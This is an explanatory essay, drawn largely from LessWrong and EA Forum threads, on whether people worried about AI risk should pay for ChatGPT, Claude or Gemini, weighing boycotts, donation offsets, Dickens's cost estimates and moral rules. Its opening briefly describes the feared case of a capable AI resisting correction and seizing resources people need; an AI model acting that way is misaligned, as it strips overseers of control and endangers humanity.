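# Should people worried about AI risk pay for ChatGPT, Claude and other AI models?

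## The question, and where it was argued

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose AI systems that answer questions, write prose and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. These are called frontier AI companies because they train the most capable AI models. Each sells access to the public, usually for about $20 a month.

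Many people who follow the field think this work could end very badly. They usually argue that the companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the aims its makers intended. They fear that a capable enough system with other aims could resist correction, take control of resources that people need, and leave humanity dead or powerless. Others worry more about people using such systems to make weapons or seize power. Both dangers are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also expressed concern publicly. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

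Should someone who believes that OpenAI is helping to bring on a catastrophe pay for ChatGPT if it saves them an hour a day? Twenty dollars makes no real difference to a company of OpenAI's size. But plenty of people refuse to buy meat even though their refusal has no noticeable effect on the meat industry, and some of them also worry about AI.

### What there is to buy

The question hardly came up before 2023, because most people used AI inside other products and never paid for it directly. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free trial in November 2022. It drew more than 100 million users in its first few months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is ChatGPT Plus Worth $20/month?* (2023), and OpenAI then began selling better access as ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and put it in the paid plan. Most customers considered only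 whether the plan was worth the money. The day after GPT-4's release, the blogger Hecker (2023) decided to keep paying a little longer to see whether it would help with writing and research, but suspected that the money would eventually go to specialised tools or manga instead.

A subscription is a monthly payment for fuller access to a company's models, such as ChatGPT's $20 plan. The free tier is the limited, unpaid version. Its limits have changed over the years, but a free ChatGPT user who reaches the usage cap still drops to a weaker model until the allowance resets, according to VICE's *grab three months of chatgpt plus for 50 percent off*. Programmers and businesses often use the API instead, which lets their own software send requests to a model, and the company charges them by the amount of use. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can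 download and run, an option that matters to people who want to use a model without paying its developer. Brendan Long, answering a LessWrong question titled *how should one feel morally about using chatbots*, saw no harm in an ordinary subscription but would consider "free-riding" on open models if his own spending ever grew large enough to matter.

Spending can now easily grow that large. The standard Claude and ChatGPT plans each cost $20 a month. OpenAI added a $200 plan in December 2024, Anthropic followed in April 2025 with plans at $100 and $200, and Google introduced one at $249.99 the next month. The people who argued in 2023 had $240 a year in mind. A $200 plan costs $2,400 a year, so any harm that scales with the money is ten times as large, and an argument that the harm is too small to matter has to hold at both prices.

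### The two forums

Most of the argument took place on two websites. LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, was founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them count AI among the most pressing problems. Anyone can register on either site, and many people write on both. The writers include AI safety researchers, programmers, students, charity workers and some employees of the AI companies, and a fair number use pseudonyms. The readership is devoted but not huge. The EA Forum's weekly email digest had about 8,000 subscribers, according to *Highlights from last week*, a March 2023 post by the digest's sender.

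Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Karma is a poor measure of opinion, partly because votes from established users count for more than votes from newcomers. A LessWrong post from May 2023, for example, had 68 points from only 34 votes. People also vote for things they think are well argued or worth discussing, whether or not they agree. LessWrong tries to separate the two by giving comments a second score for agreement. In the thread on how to feel about chatbots, Thomas Kwa, who called using them a "no-brainer", had 9 points for karma and 3 for agreement. A user named Alexei, who refuses to use ChatGPT at all, had 7 and −1. Readers apparently found Alexei's comment nearly as worthwhile to read, but leaned slightly against his refusal. With numbers that small, two or three different voters could have reversed the result.

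Votes and comments show roughly how much attention a subject got, and this one got little. The LessWrong thread on GPT-4's release drew 150 comments, while all the threads that week about whether to pay for GPT-4, or whether to boycott such systems, drew fewer than 40 in total. The forums are a good record of which arguments people made but a bad guide to how many people held each view, especially among the larger public that worries about AI and never posts on either site.

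### Four days in March 2023

The first of those threads appeared on March 15, the day after GPT-4's release, when a LessWrong user called lmbp published *Why not just boycott LLMs?* (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots). The post, which lmbp admitted was hastily written, was a plea for a boycott modelled on veganism. People on the forums already agreed that race dynamics (the pressure on AI companies to move faster and take less care because rivals might overtake them) were bad, so lmbp wondered why there had been so little talk of a boycott. Under lmbp's flexible proposal, people would use the products as little as possible or adopt them as late as possible, and wouldn't advertise them.

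lmbp's most interesting argument was that professional norms had not yet settled. Some people applying for PhDs that year had still not polished their proposals with a chatbot, and committees did not yet expect that level of polish. Abstaining was therefore still only a small disadvantage, and if enough people abstained, the norm of using chatbots might take longer to form. lmbp conceded that use might become unavoidable before long. Anyone who repeats the argument today has to show that abstaining is still only a small disadvantage.

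On the evening of March 16, another LessWrong user, nem, asked whether it was a bad idea to pay for GPT-4, which nem found very useful, and raised the idea of matching each payment with a donation to AI safety research. Less than three hours later, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, posted a similar plan on both forums, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023). An offset is a donation meant to cancel the harm done by a purchase.

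Then on March 18 Nick Laing, a doctor who runs rural health centres in Uganda, posted a list of pros and cons on the EA Forum. Laing declined to take a side and apologised for how shallow the thoughts were. The list was the first attempt to put the main considerations on both sides together, and it covers most of what people have argued since.

Laing's post drew little attention. The EA Forum's *ChatGPT* topic page shows it at 14 points, compared with 75 for Ladish's post on offsets and 46 for a set of practical tips on using chatbots in research. Ladish's post may have scored higher simply because he made a definite proposal, while Laing only asked a question. It's also possible that readers preferred paying and offsetting the harm to not paying.

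### Laing's list

Laing's first reason for a boycott was that subscribing directly increases the chance of doom, because it gives money to perhaps the most advanced AI company in the world, which will use it to improve its AI. Laing didn't estimate the size of this increase, so a reader who thinks the effect is real but absurdly small can accept the whole argument and subscribe anyway.

The second was integrity. Laing imagined a friend asking whether you had signed up for the new ChatGPT. You say that it looks amazing but you decided against it, the friend asks why, and you have a conversation about AI risk that would not otherwise have happened. People might also take a warning more seriously from someone who had given something up. This benefit comes from the conversation, so it would remain even if $20 made no difference to OpenAI. It does depend on the friend asking, and on their being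 impressed rather than puzzled. One commenter thought that a boycott would look like a feeble protest by frightened technophobes, whereas thoughtful users could press for responsibility from within the public conversation.

The third consideration was precedent. Animal rights activists are usually vegan or vegetarian, and some climate activists don't fly. Laing suggested that people worried about AI should find out why earlier movements chose to abstain, but didn't claim that they should copy them. The fact that movements abstain isn't evidence that abstaining works. In an earlier post, lmbp had reported that the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020 while meat consumption fell. Those figures show that a small group of abstainers can grow, but not that the abstainers caused the fall. Someone replying to lmbp argued that giving up ChatGPT could put a person at a real disadvantage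 at work, whereas vegans can say that their food is tasty and affordable, and hardly any well-paid job requires eating meat.

Laing's first argument against a boycott was that systemic change matters more than personal change. This argument makes two separate claims. The first is that one person's payment makes little or no difference, which contradicts the first argument for a boycott. The second is that attention is scarce, so people who publicize their own abstention may draw effort away from lobbying governments and from alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). The second claim could be true even if the first were false, but it is a much stronger objection to campaigning than to quietly not subscribing, which takes no time.

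The next argument was that people who hope to make AI safe, or to talk sensibly about it, need to know what it can do. Laing thought this applied most to those who work on safety directly and somewhat to everybody else. In 2023 this was a reason to pay, because the free tier gave a misleading picture of what AI could do. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made the point in a passage that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted that December. When Mollick asked his audiences, nearly everyone had used free ChatGPT but almost no one used GPT-4. He had come to think this was why so many people were unimpressed by AI. How much a person has to pay to stay informed, and for how many months, is a separate question. A researcher who tests each new model for a week has a far weaker case for a permanent subscription than one who needs it every day.

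Laing's last serious reason was money. If the tool makes someone more productive, that person can earn more and give more to organisations working on alignment. A gift equal to the subscription would count as an offset, an idea for which Laing thanked Ladish, and a larger gift would do better than break even. A commenter wanted to widen this from donations to good work of any kind, in the way that a talk on veganism might make up for the flight to deliver it. The widened version is easier to satisfy and easier to abuse. Donations leave a receipt, while almost anybody can persuade themselves that their work is good for the world and that a chatbot helps with it. Three days earlier lmbp had warned of exactly this, that people might reach for such reasons when the real attraction was novelty, convenience or the fear of falling behind. (Laing's list closed with a fourth reason, a joke: when ChatGPT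 finally slaughters humanity, it may spare its paying customers.)

The comments under the post added two considerations missing from the list. One commenter thought consumer subscriptions mattered little because most of the money would come from Microsoft building OpenAI's models into everything it sold, and asked whether Laing planned to boycott Windows as well. The same commenter thought that OpenAI paid somewhat more attention to safety than a large corporation normally would, and that people should reward companies for leaning in the right direction. By that reasoning, whether to subscribe depends partly on the company's merits. In March 2023 subscribers had few companies to choose from, because Anthropic did not offer a consumer subscription until that September.

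A commenter named Sanjay made the other addition, that a boycott would make more sense if a coherent AI safety activist movement existed to organise it. To explain why none did, one person who replied described a distaste for activism among effective altruists, particularly those from the rationalist circles around LessWrong, who associated it with partisanship and performance. The same person doubted that a mass movement could choose the right demands when AI policy experts did not yet know what to ask for. Laing had many activist friends and remembered them as focused and very well informed. Both were drawing only on people they knew.

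The argument has recurred several times since the first threads in March 2023. In May and June 2024 some forum users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions after a run of bad news about OpenAI's conduct and the departure of safety researchers. A numerical estimate of how large a donation would offset a subscription appeared in October 2025. In 2026 organised campaigns, supported by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, called on the public to drop ChatGPT. The same year, an EA Forum writer asked in *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt* whether even a 5% chance of harming or reforming OpenAI might be worth the movement's energy and money.

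## How a $20 payment might speed up AI, and by how much

Nick Laing's list gave no figure for how much a subscription raises the chance of doom. Estimating one means tracing how the payment could speed up AI. When a customer pays $20, the company's revenue goes up, and investors value the company more highly. The company sells them shares at that higher value, spends the proceeds on chips, electricity and researchers, and builds a stronger model a little sooner. If stronger models are dangerous, especially when they arrive before anyone knows how to control them, the risk goes up. The final effect is roughly the product of the effects at each step, so it is almost zero if any one of them is close to zero.

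A $20 monthly subscription is a tiny share of OpenAI's revenue. The company ended November 2026 with annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A year of the plan costs $240, or about 1/208,000,000 of that.

OpenAI's spending is larger still. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the gap between cash spent and cash received at $45 billion for the year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gave 2026 revenue as about $35 billion. Together, these figures imply spending of roughly $80 billion this year, so $240 would cover about a tenth of a second.

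### What the company keeps

OpenAI can't spend the whole $20 on research, because it also has to run the model for the subscriber. If the subscriber asks only a few questions a week, the company keeps most of the money. Heavy users may cost more than they pay. The owner of one small software business calculated that the output from their Claude subscription would have cost $2,422 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices. Those prices probably include a healthy margin, so Anthropic's cost was lower, but it could easily lose money on a customer like that.

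Individual subscribers also matter less to these companies than they did in 2023. Anthropic now gets most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's president said in November that the company gets most of its revenue from sales to businesses, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). A $20 payment could still have an effect, but after serving the customer, the company could keep most of the $20, lose money, or end up anywhere in between. The payment's effect on investors is therefore the more interesting question.

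### Would investors have supplied the money anyway?

Brendan Long, who defended ordinary subscriptions in an answer on LessWrong, thinks that paying for ChatGPT adds nothing to the resources behind AI because the big companies aren't limited by funding. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, he argues, it would sell that much more stock.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to raise $10 billion by selling 1% of itself. If new subscribers increase its value to $1.01 trillion, it can raise the same $10 billion by selling 0.99%. Existing shareholders keep a slightly larger part of the company (less "dilution"), but the research budget doesn't change. On Long's view, a subscription therefore gives OpenAI's shareholders a very small benefit.

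In May 2024, a commenter in an EA Forum thread about cancelling ChatGPT subscriptions made a good argument that it is misleading to describe a subscription as giving OpenAI $20. The commenter reasoned that training a model is very expensive, that the company may never earn the money back, and that investors would lose interest if everyone used the free version. On this view, a subscription raises OpenAI's real and perceived ability to make money from its products by 1/N, where N is the number of subscribers.

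In late 2026, OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $25 for each dollar of annualized revenue, so a year's $240 subscription corresponds to about $6,000 of valuation. But that figure, like the commenter's 1/N, is an average. The first million people who paid for ChatGPT showed investors that people would pay for a chatbot. Investors no longer doubt that, but they worry about whether revenue will ever exceed costs. One more subscriber is very weak evidence that it will.

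Two attempts to raise money late in 2026 offer a rough test of Long's argument. If he is right, a company whose valuation falls should sell a larger share to raise the same sum. OpenAI instead offered a smaller share when its valuation fell. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, which would have been about 2.1% of the company. When demand fell short, it sought $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, or 1.6%. By early December it had secured about $11 billion.

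When Anthropic listed on the stock market, it seems to have taken more money when investors offered it, whereas Long would have expected it to sell fewer shares. Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. That would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion, and an option for the banks to buy more shares could have raised the total to about $72 billion. Dina reports that Anthropic ended up raising more than $100 billion, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same shares.

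These swings in what investors would pay were enormous, and no one's $20 payment caused them. They also had several causes. In OpenAI's case, annualized revenue had been flat for two months, but investors were also worried about how much cash the company needed. Still, the two cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company first decides how much money it needs and the share price then determines only who owns how much of the company.

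How the companies spend is better evidence for Long's view. The Information put OpenAI's 2026 cash burn roughly 80% above the earlier forecast, so OpenAI's trouble with investors had not yet made it frugal. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, so it could have kept spending at that rate for two years with no revenue. A sensible manager with that much money available would not cancel a training run because a few thousand people unsubscribed.

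Anthropic probably wanted another $100 billion because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. A company can make promises that large only if suppliers and lenders believe it will have the income to keep them, so revenue could matter even when the company has plenty of cash.

Customers also cover a much larger share of AI companies' costs than they used to. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives figures that add up to $33.2 billion of revenue and $34.5 billion of operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic's customers covered about 96% of its operating costs. OpenAI's revenue covers about 44% of the roughly $80 billion it is spending this year, but its forecasts for 2027 (revenue of $105 billion and a further cash burn of $40 billion) would bring that to about 72%. Long's argument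 fits a company that depends on investors' money, and both companies are coming to depend on it less.

### From money to stronger models

More money speeds up AI only if the company can buy something useful with it, and chips, electricity and good researchers are all scarce. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic can still buy more computing power with extra money, though at a high price. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Some of that capacity is used to answer customers' questions, and only the rest goes to building the next model.

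In the March 2023 thread that nem started on LessWrong, one commenter suggested two ways revenue might slow OpenAI down, and called both "galaxy-brained" (too clever to trust). First, if GPT-4 was already earning billions, OpenAI's executives might be less willing to risk billions more, and perhaps a safety disaster, to rush out GPT-5. Second, paying customers might use up so much of OpenAI's computing capacity that it would have to raise its prices, or delay cutting them, which would price out some of the research that relies on heavy API use.

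Neither idea has held up well. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its operating expenses rose by about 65%. It met the demand by renting more computers, and it also lowered its prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between those quarters by about $600 million. A weak form of the second idea may still be true over a few weeks, when a company has a fixed number of chips and can't train models on the ones serving customers. The commenter thought paying would realistically have a minimal effect in either direction.

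For the payment to increase risk, stronger models must also be more dangerous. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, saw no strong reason to think that higher revenue would increase what companies spend on alignment research, which might offset some of that risk. He expected the extra revenue to speed up everything else.

### Dickens's estimate

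Dickens is the only writer in these threads who tried to quantify the whole chain. His *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (October 4, 2025) estimates how much a person would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of each dollar paid to an AI company. Whether or not cancelling harm this way is legitimate, the estimate is useful here because it expresses the harm of a subscription in dollars without requiring agreement on the probability of extinction.

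Dickens started by estimating how much a dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue, but he thought most of this came from hopes for future products, so he used 7, the multiple for a typical startup. He then assumed that a company raises new capital equal to 5% to 20% of its valuation. He divided the extra capital by the yearly spending of all frontier AI companies, which he put at $66 billion for 2026. The result is the share of the industry's harm that the dollar causes.

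Dickens then needs to know how much it would cost to cancel all of that harm. He calls this the hardest number to estimate, and it is close to a guess. He thought that the AI safety community spent $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion. This assumes that money alone can make AI safe, which he says is clearly false but necessary for the calculation.

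A central case uses the geometric mean of each range. For the 5–20% range, that is 10%, which is twice 5% and half of 20%. The geometric mean is about $55 million for the safety budget and about 32 for the multiplier, which gives a total cost of roughly $1.7 billion.

7 × 10% = $0.70 of extra capital for each $1 of revenue

$0.70 ÷ $66 billion × $1.7 billion ≈ $0.018

So a dollar paid to an AI company does about as much harm as 1.8 cents given to AI safety does good. Offsetting a $20 monthly subscription would take a donation of 36 cents a month. Dickens's own results were higher. Half of the simulated cases came out above 6 cents per dollar (the median), and the average of all cases (the mean) was 87 cents, or about $17 a month for a $20 subscription.

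The mean of Dickens's model is more than 14 times its median because the model multiplies uncertain numbers together. When several of them are high at once, the product is enormous, but it can never fall below zero, so a few extreme cases can pull the mean far above the median. For example, suppose the right donation is 6 cents in 99 of 100 equally likely cases and $81 in the last. The median is then 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents, nearly all of it from one case. If Dickens's results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for such products, the right donation in the worst 1% of cases is $13 or more per dollar, and those cases supply about half of the mean.

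The ranges in the post are too narrow to produce the 87 cents by themselves. With a valuation multiple of 7, taking the worst end of every range gives only 21 cents per dollar. Dickens used Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, in which a range normally covers 90% of the probability. Allowing for the other 10% raises the mean only to about 3 cents. Something else in the model must vary far more widely, most likely the valuation multiple, since Dickens saw arguments for anything from "hardly at all" to "a lot". The 87 cents therefore depends heavily on how much probability he gave to extreme cases.

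For someone who wants to break even on average, the mean is the right donation if the extreme cases are ones in which a subscription does unusually great harm, but it is far too high if they are ones in which safety is unusually expensive. Suppose cancelling all of the industry's harm costs either $1 billion or $100 billion, with equal probability, and a subscription causes one billionth of that harm. The donation needed is then either $1 or $100, with a mean of $50.50. But a donation of just $1.98 already breaks even on average, because it cancels nearly twice the subscription's harm in the cheap case and almost none in the expensive one.

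The $66 billion looks like a mistake. Dickens listed $13 billion raised by Anthropic, $40 billion by OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion by xAI, a total of $63 billion. He assumed that these companies accounted for half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months, which implies industry spending of $126 billion over that period, or $84 billion a year. Using $84 billion lowers all the results by about a fifth. The mean falls to 68 cents and the median to about 5 cents, a small change compared with the gap between them.

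Correcting a larger omission would instead raise the estimate. Dickens counts the capital that a dollar of revenue attracts, but not the dollar itself. If the company also spends that dollar, the extra spending in the central case is $1.70 rather than $0.70, and the donation rises from 1.8 cents to about 4.4 cents. The true figure is probably between the two, because part of the dollar is spent on serving the customer.

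### The same sum in late 2026

The companies have grown so much since October 2025 that most of the inputs are out of date. OpenAI is spending about $80 billion in 2026. Anthropic will spend about $52 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's is cash and Anthropic's includes accounting charges such as stock-based pay.) Together that is about $132 billion. If the two companies account for half of the industry's spending, as Dickens assumed of his three, the industry total is about $264 billion.

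The table uses his method and his figure for the cost of cancelling the harm. For 2026, it uses each company's ratio of valuation to annualized revenue, without his discount for hype, and the share of its valuation that the company raised or hoped to raise in its latest offering.

| | Dickens's central case | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation per $1 of revenue | $7 | $25 | $22 |
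| Share of valuation raised | 10% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| New capital per $1 of revenue | $0.70 | $0.40 | $1.47 |
| Industry spending per year | $66 billion | $264 billion | $264 billion |
| Cost of cancelling all the harm | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Donation per $1 paid | 1.8 cents | 0.3 cents | 1 cent |
| Donation per $20 month | 36 cents | 5 cents | 19 cents |

Anthropic's result is higher than OpenAI's only because Anthropic raised more money relative to its sales. A company that raises money twice in a year would also score higher than one that raises it once, so the difference between the two columns isn't very meaningful.

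The new results are lower than the old one mainly because the industry is four times as large, so one customer is a smaller part of it. They also assume that cancelling the industry's harm still costs $1.7 billion, which may be too low now. If that cost has grown in proportion to the industry, the donation is about 1 cent per dollar for OpenAI and 4 cents for Anthropic. The cost of making up for the extra company spending is much harder to estimate than the spending itself, and more financial reporting won't make it easier.

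If $264 billion buys a year of AI progress, and a company spends all of a $240 annual subscription, that subscription brings progress forward by roughly three hundredths of a second. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because doubling the money doesn't double the speed and much of the spending goes to running models for customers. The capital that a subscription attracts would raise the estimate, but by Anthropic's ratio, it would multiply it by at most about two and a half.

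### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

Some people on the forums think it's a mistake to dismiss three hundredths of a second because it's so short. The person who started the cancellation thread in May 2024 accepted that $20 a month had only a tiny chance of leading to an unsafe AI. But they argued that when multiplied by the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might ever live, even that chance could make paying OpenAI the worst thing that many effective altruists regularly did. This is an expected value argument, which judges an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

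The time estimate makes the argument worth taking seriously. Suppose AI is going to kill everyone, and a subscription makes it happen three hundredths of a second sooner. About 8.2 billion people each lose that much time, which adds up to roughly seven and a half years of life. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% would expect a loss of about nine months. That is a lot of harm from a year of ChatGPT, and it doesn't include future generations. By the same reasoning, if AI is going to cure most diseases, getting there slightly sooner saves some lives.

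In nem's thread, one LessWrong user imagined a more specific way that paying could lead to disaster. An extra $60 a quarter might push OpenAI's revenue just high enough to round up to a bigger number, which might encourage someone on the team to work a little harder on making the models more capable. The user suggested that even a 0.00000001% chance of this leading to catastrophe would matter once you multiplied it by all the people who might ever exist.

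That probability is one in 10 billion, which comes to 0.8 expected deaths for $60, counting only people now alive. Nobody has an intuition for the difference between one in 10 billion and one in 10 trillion, so it helps to work down from the total. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, or 167 million payments of $60. If each payment added one in 10 billion to the chance of extinction, together they would add about 1.7 percentage points every quarter. Some pessimists would accept that, but anyone who thinks the quarterly total is closer to one in 10,000 has to divide the original figure by about 170. That leaves about one expected death per quarter for every 200 customers, which is still not obviously negligible.

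Dividing a total by the number of payments assumes that each payment does an equal share of the harm. Philosophers have debated this kind of assumption, mostly in discussions of buying meat. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considered a shop that orders chickens in batches of 25. Every 25th sale triggers an order for another 25 chickens, and the other sales change nothing. A customer who doesn't know the count therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. On average, that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the shop ordered them one at a time.

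The same reasoning applies to rounding. If OpenAI's managers noticed revenue only in steps of $10 million, a $60 payment would have about six chances in a million of pushing the figure over a step, and would then have the effect of $10 million. The average harm would therefore be the same as if managers noticed every dollar.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson argued that real supply chains, unlike Kagan's shop, contain waste and slack that absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. The chance that one purchase makes a difference can then be far smaller than one in 25, or whatever the batch size is, and the expected effect can be well below the average.

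Anthropic has two years of cash and credit, which is far more slack than a chicken farmer has, and its contracts for computing run for years. Those facts favour Budolfson. But the slack is limited, and a customer who doesn't know where it ends should expect an effect nearer the average. Investors may also have less slack than managers, because they price companies on growth, and a company that narrowly misses its sales forecast can lose a good deal of its value. OpenAI's latest quarter was running nearly 20% below its internal projections, so a handful of subscribers could not have made the difference between meeting and missing them, but nobody could be sure of that when they signed up. An effect somewhat below the average seems the most reasonable guess, and there is little reason to put it at exactly zero.

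### When both sides of the comparison grow

A commenter on Jeffrey Ladish's 2023 post about donation offsets accepted the expected value argument in principle but thought it failed in practice, because the size of the catastrophe also multiplies the importance of everything else a person does about AI. If extinction is so bad that even Ladish's tiny contribution to OpenAI matters, then his security work matters enormously too.

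If a subscription raises the probability of the loss, L, by p, and a person's work lowers it by q, then the harm is p × L and the benefit is q × L. The harm as a fraction of the benefit is p/q, which doesn't depend on L, so counting trillions of future people increases both the harm and the benefit without changing the fraction. The commenter guessed that Ladish's share of ChatGPT's effect was vastly smaller than the effect of his job, and that people who don't work on AI could still do far more through donations. The example Ladish set didn't change this, because the commenter doubted that anyone's abstention would win over more than about five other people.

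Dickens's model estimates this fraction, with donations in place of work, so he never had to say how likely extinction was. Another estimate came in a reply to an EA Forum post by Jacob Watts, who wanted a way to pay for chatbots without supporting companies he disliked. The commenter told him not to worry about it, and thought that giving $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, would more than offset paying $20 a month, which works out to about 4 cents donated per dollar spent.

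When someone asked where the ratio came from, the commenter admitted they hadn't really thought about it, but sketched a method. They treated the $20 as money the company found on the ground, and assumed that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in spending on more capable AI. On Dickens's figures for both kinds of spending, a $240 subscription would need an offsetting donation of only 11 to 36 cents a year, so the suggested $10 would be more than enough. Dickens gets much larger numbers chiefly because he thinks safety spending would have to grow by 10 to 100 times to cancel the harm. The commenter didn't think the probability of doom was a crux, and by the logic of p/q it shouldn't be.

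The ratio argument overlooks that most people could cancel the subscription and keep their job, so having an important job doesn't by itself justify paying. Whether they should cancel depends on how much worse they would do the job without the subscription. If a safety researcher would be 1% less effective, cancelling would lose 0.01 × q × L and save p × L, so they should keep paying as long as p is less than a hundredth of q. That seems likely for anyone whose work does much good. The same reasoning applies to a donor who earns more with the tool and gives away enough of the difference.

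It doesn't cover somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays and neither works on AI safety nor gives to it. The pleasure of a well-planned holiday doesn't grow with the number of people who might die, so L remains on the harm side of the calculation. That person could make up for the subscription with a donation, probably of less than a dollar a month on the central estimates. If they don't, their payment does the same harm, even though other people's work on AI matters far more than $20.

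## Whether paying is wrong even if it changes almost nothing

Some people would refuse to pay for ChatGPT even if they knew their $20 changed nothing. Someone who asked on LessWrong how one should feel morally about using chatbots was close to that position. They accepted that their own use made almost no difference, but they still felt a strong disdain for chatbots and wanted to know whether that was the right way to feel.

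### The best restaurant in town

The asker described a case in which someone killed your family, got away with it, and now runs the best restaurant in town. Eating there would do no further harm, but most people still wouldn't consider it. If AI companies are probably leading everyone to their deaths, perhaps their customers should feel the same aversion.

Thomas Kwa, who was happy to use chatbots, objected that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT recklessly but not maliciously. Someone replied that if the restaurant owner had killed the family through recklessness, most people would still feel disdain and eat elsewhere. That seems right. Parents whose child was killed by a drunk driver would be unlikely to eat at the driver's restaurant, even though he isn't a murderer.

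Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. The heads of the leading companies know about the risk, since they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. People disagree about whether their reason for taking it is good enough. Some think a careful company has to stay among the leaders because a careless one would otherwise take its place, and anyone who believes this of a particular company won't consider it reckless.

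A bigger problem with the analogy is that no AI company has killed your family. People who avoid the restaurant are being loyal to relatives they have lost, and nobody can be loyal in that way to the victims of a catastrophe that may never happen. But the analogy also understates the case against the companies, because the owner's cooking had nothing to do with the deaths, whereas a chatbot is an early version of the technology people fear. A closer comparison might be a restaurant owner who speeds through town making deliveries, has so far hit nobody, and is saving up for a faster van. Many people would stop ordering from him without first working out how much their orders contributed to the van.

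The original analogy works better for people who object to something the companies have already done. In *Objections to "AI"*, Eugen Rochko, the founder of Mastodon, argues that companies trained their language models on stolen works. If that training was theft, the theft has already happened, and a customer benefits from it whether or not their next $20 leads to more.

### Rules that ignore the size of the effect

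Alexei, who answered the same LessWrong question, doesn't use ChatGPT or anything like it. He thinks "basic moral logic" rules out engaging with a technology that could end very badly, and he compares using it to destroying a commons that nobody can easily repair. He finds it laughable to justify using it by citing one's own productivity. He calls abstaining a personal moral choice, much like a vegan's, and says he will still love the people around him who use ChatGPT.

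Alexei also argues that a consumer's choice is all the leverage a consumer has. This is an argument about effects, and not a very good one, because having no other leverage doesn't make the choice more effective. The comparison with a commons is more promising. One extra sheep does no noticeable damage to a shared pasture, but a rule that lets everyone add a sheep will ruin it.

Another LessWrong user, JBlack, refuses to pay any of the AI companies because all of them are racing. On that view, switching from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't help, even if Anthropic is much more careful.

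In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the principle behind such refusals. A deontological bar is a rule that people shouldn't break even when breaking it seems likely to do good. Alexander's example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone who thinks a particular assassination would help is probably wrong. Even if they are right, far more people believe they can predict which assassinations would help than can, so everyone is safer if nobody tries.

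It's hard to say which other acts should be ruled out whatever good they might do. Alexander first considers asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If every country abolished its army, war would end, but Ukraine would be foolish to go first. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that most people keep. That rule lets Ukraine have an army, but it also seems to let Alexander mislead his readers for a good cause, since plenty of other bloggers already mislead theirs. His best attempt combines the two into a rule that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless so many people ignore the norm that keeping it would let your enemy take advantage of your cooperation.

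Alexander thinks any norm against supporting AI companies has thoroughly broken down, because the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He concludes that supporting the more responsible companies isn't morally off-limits. But he notes that the same reasoning would excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others, and he doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

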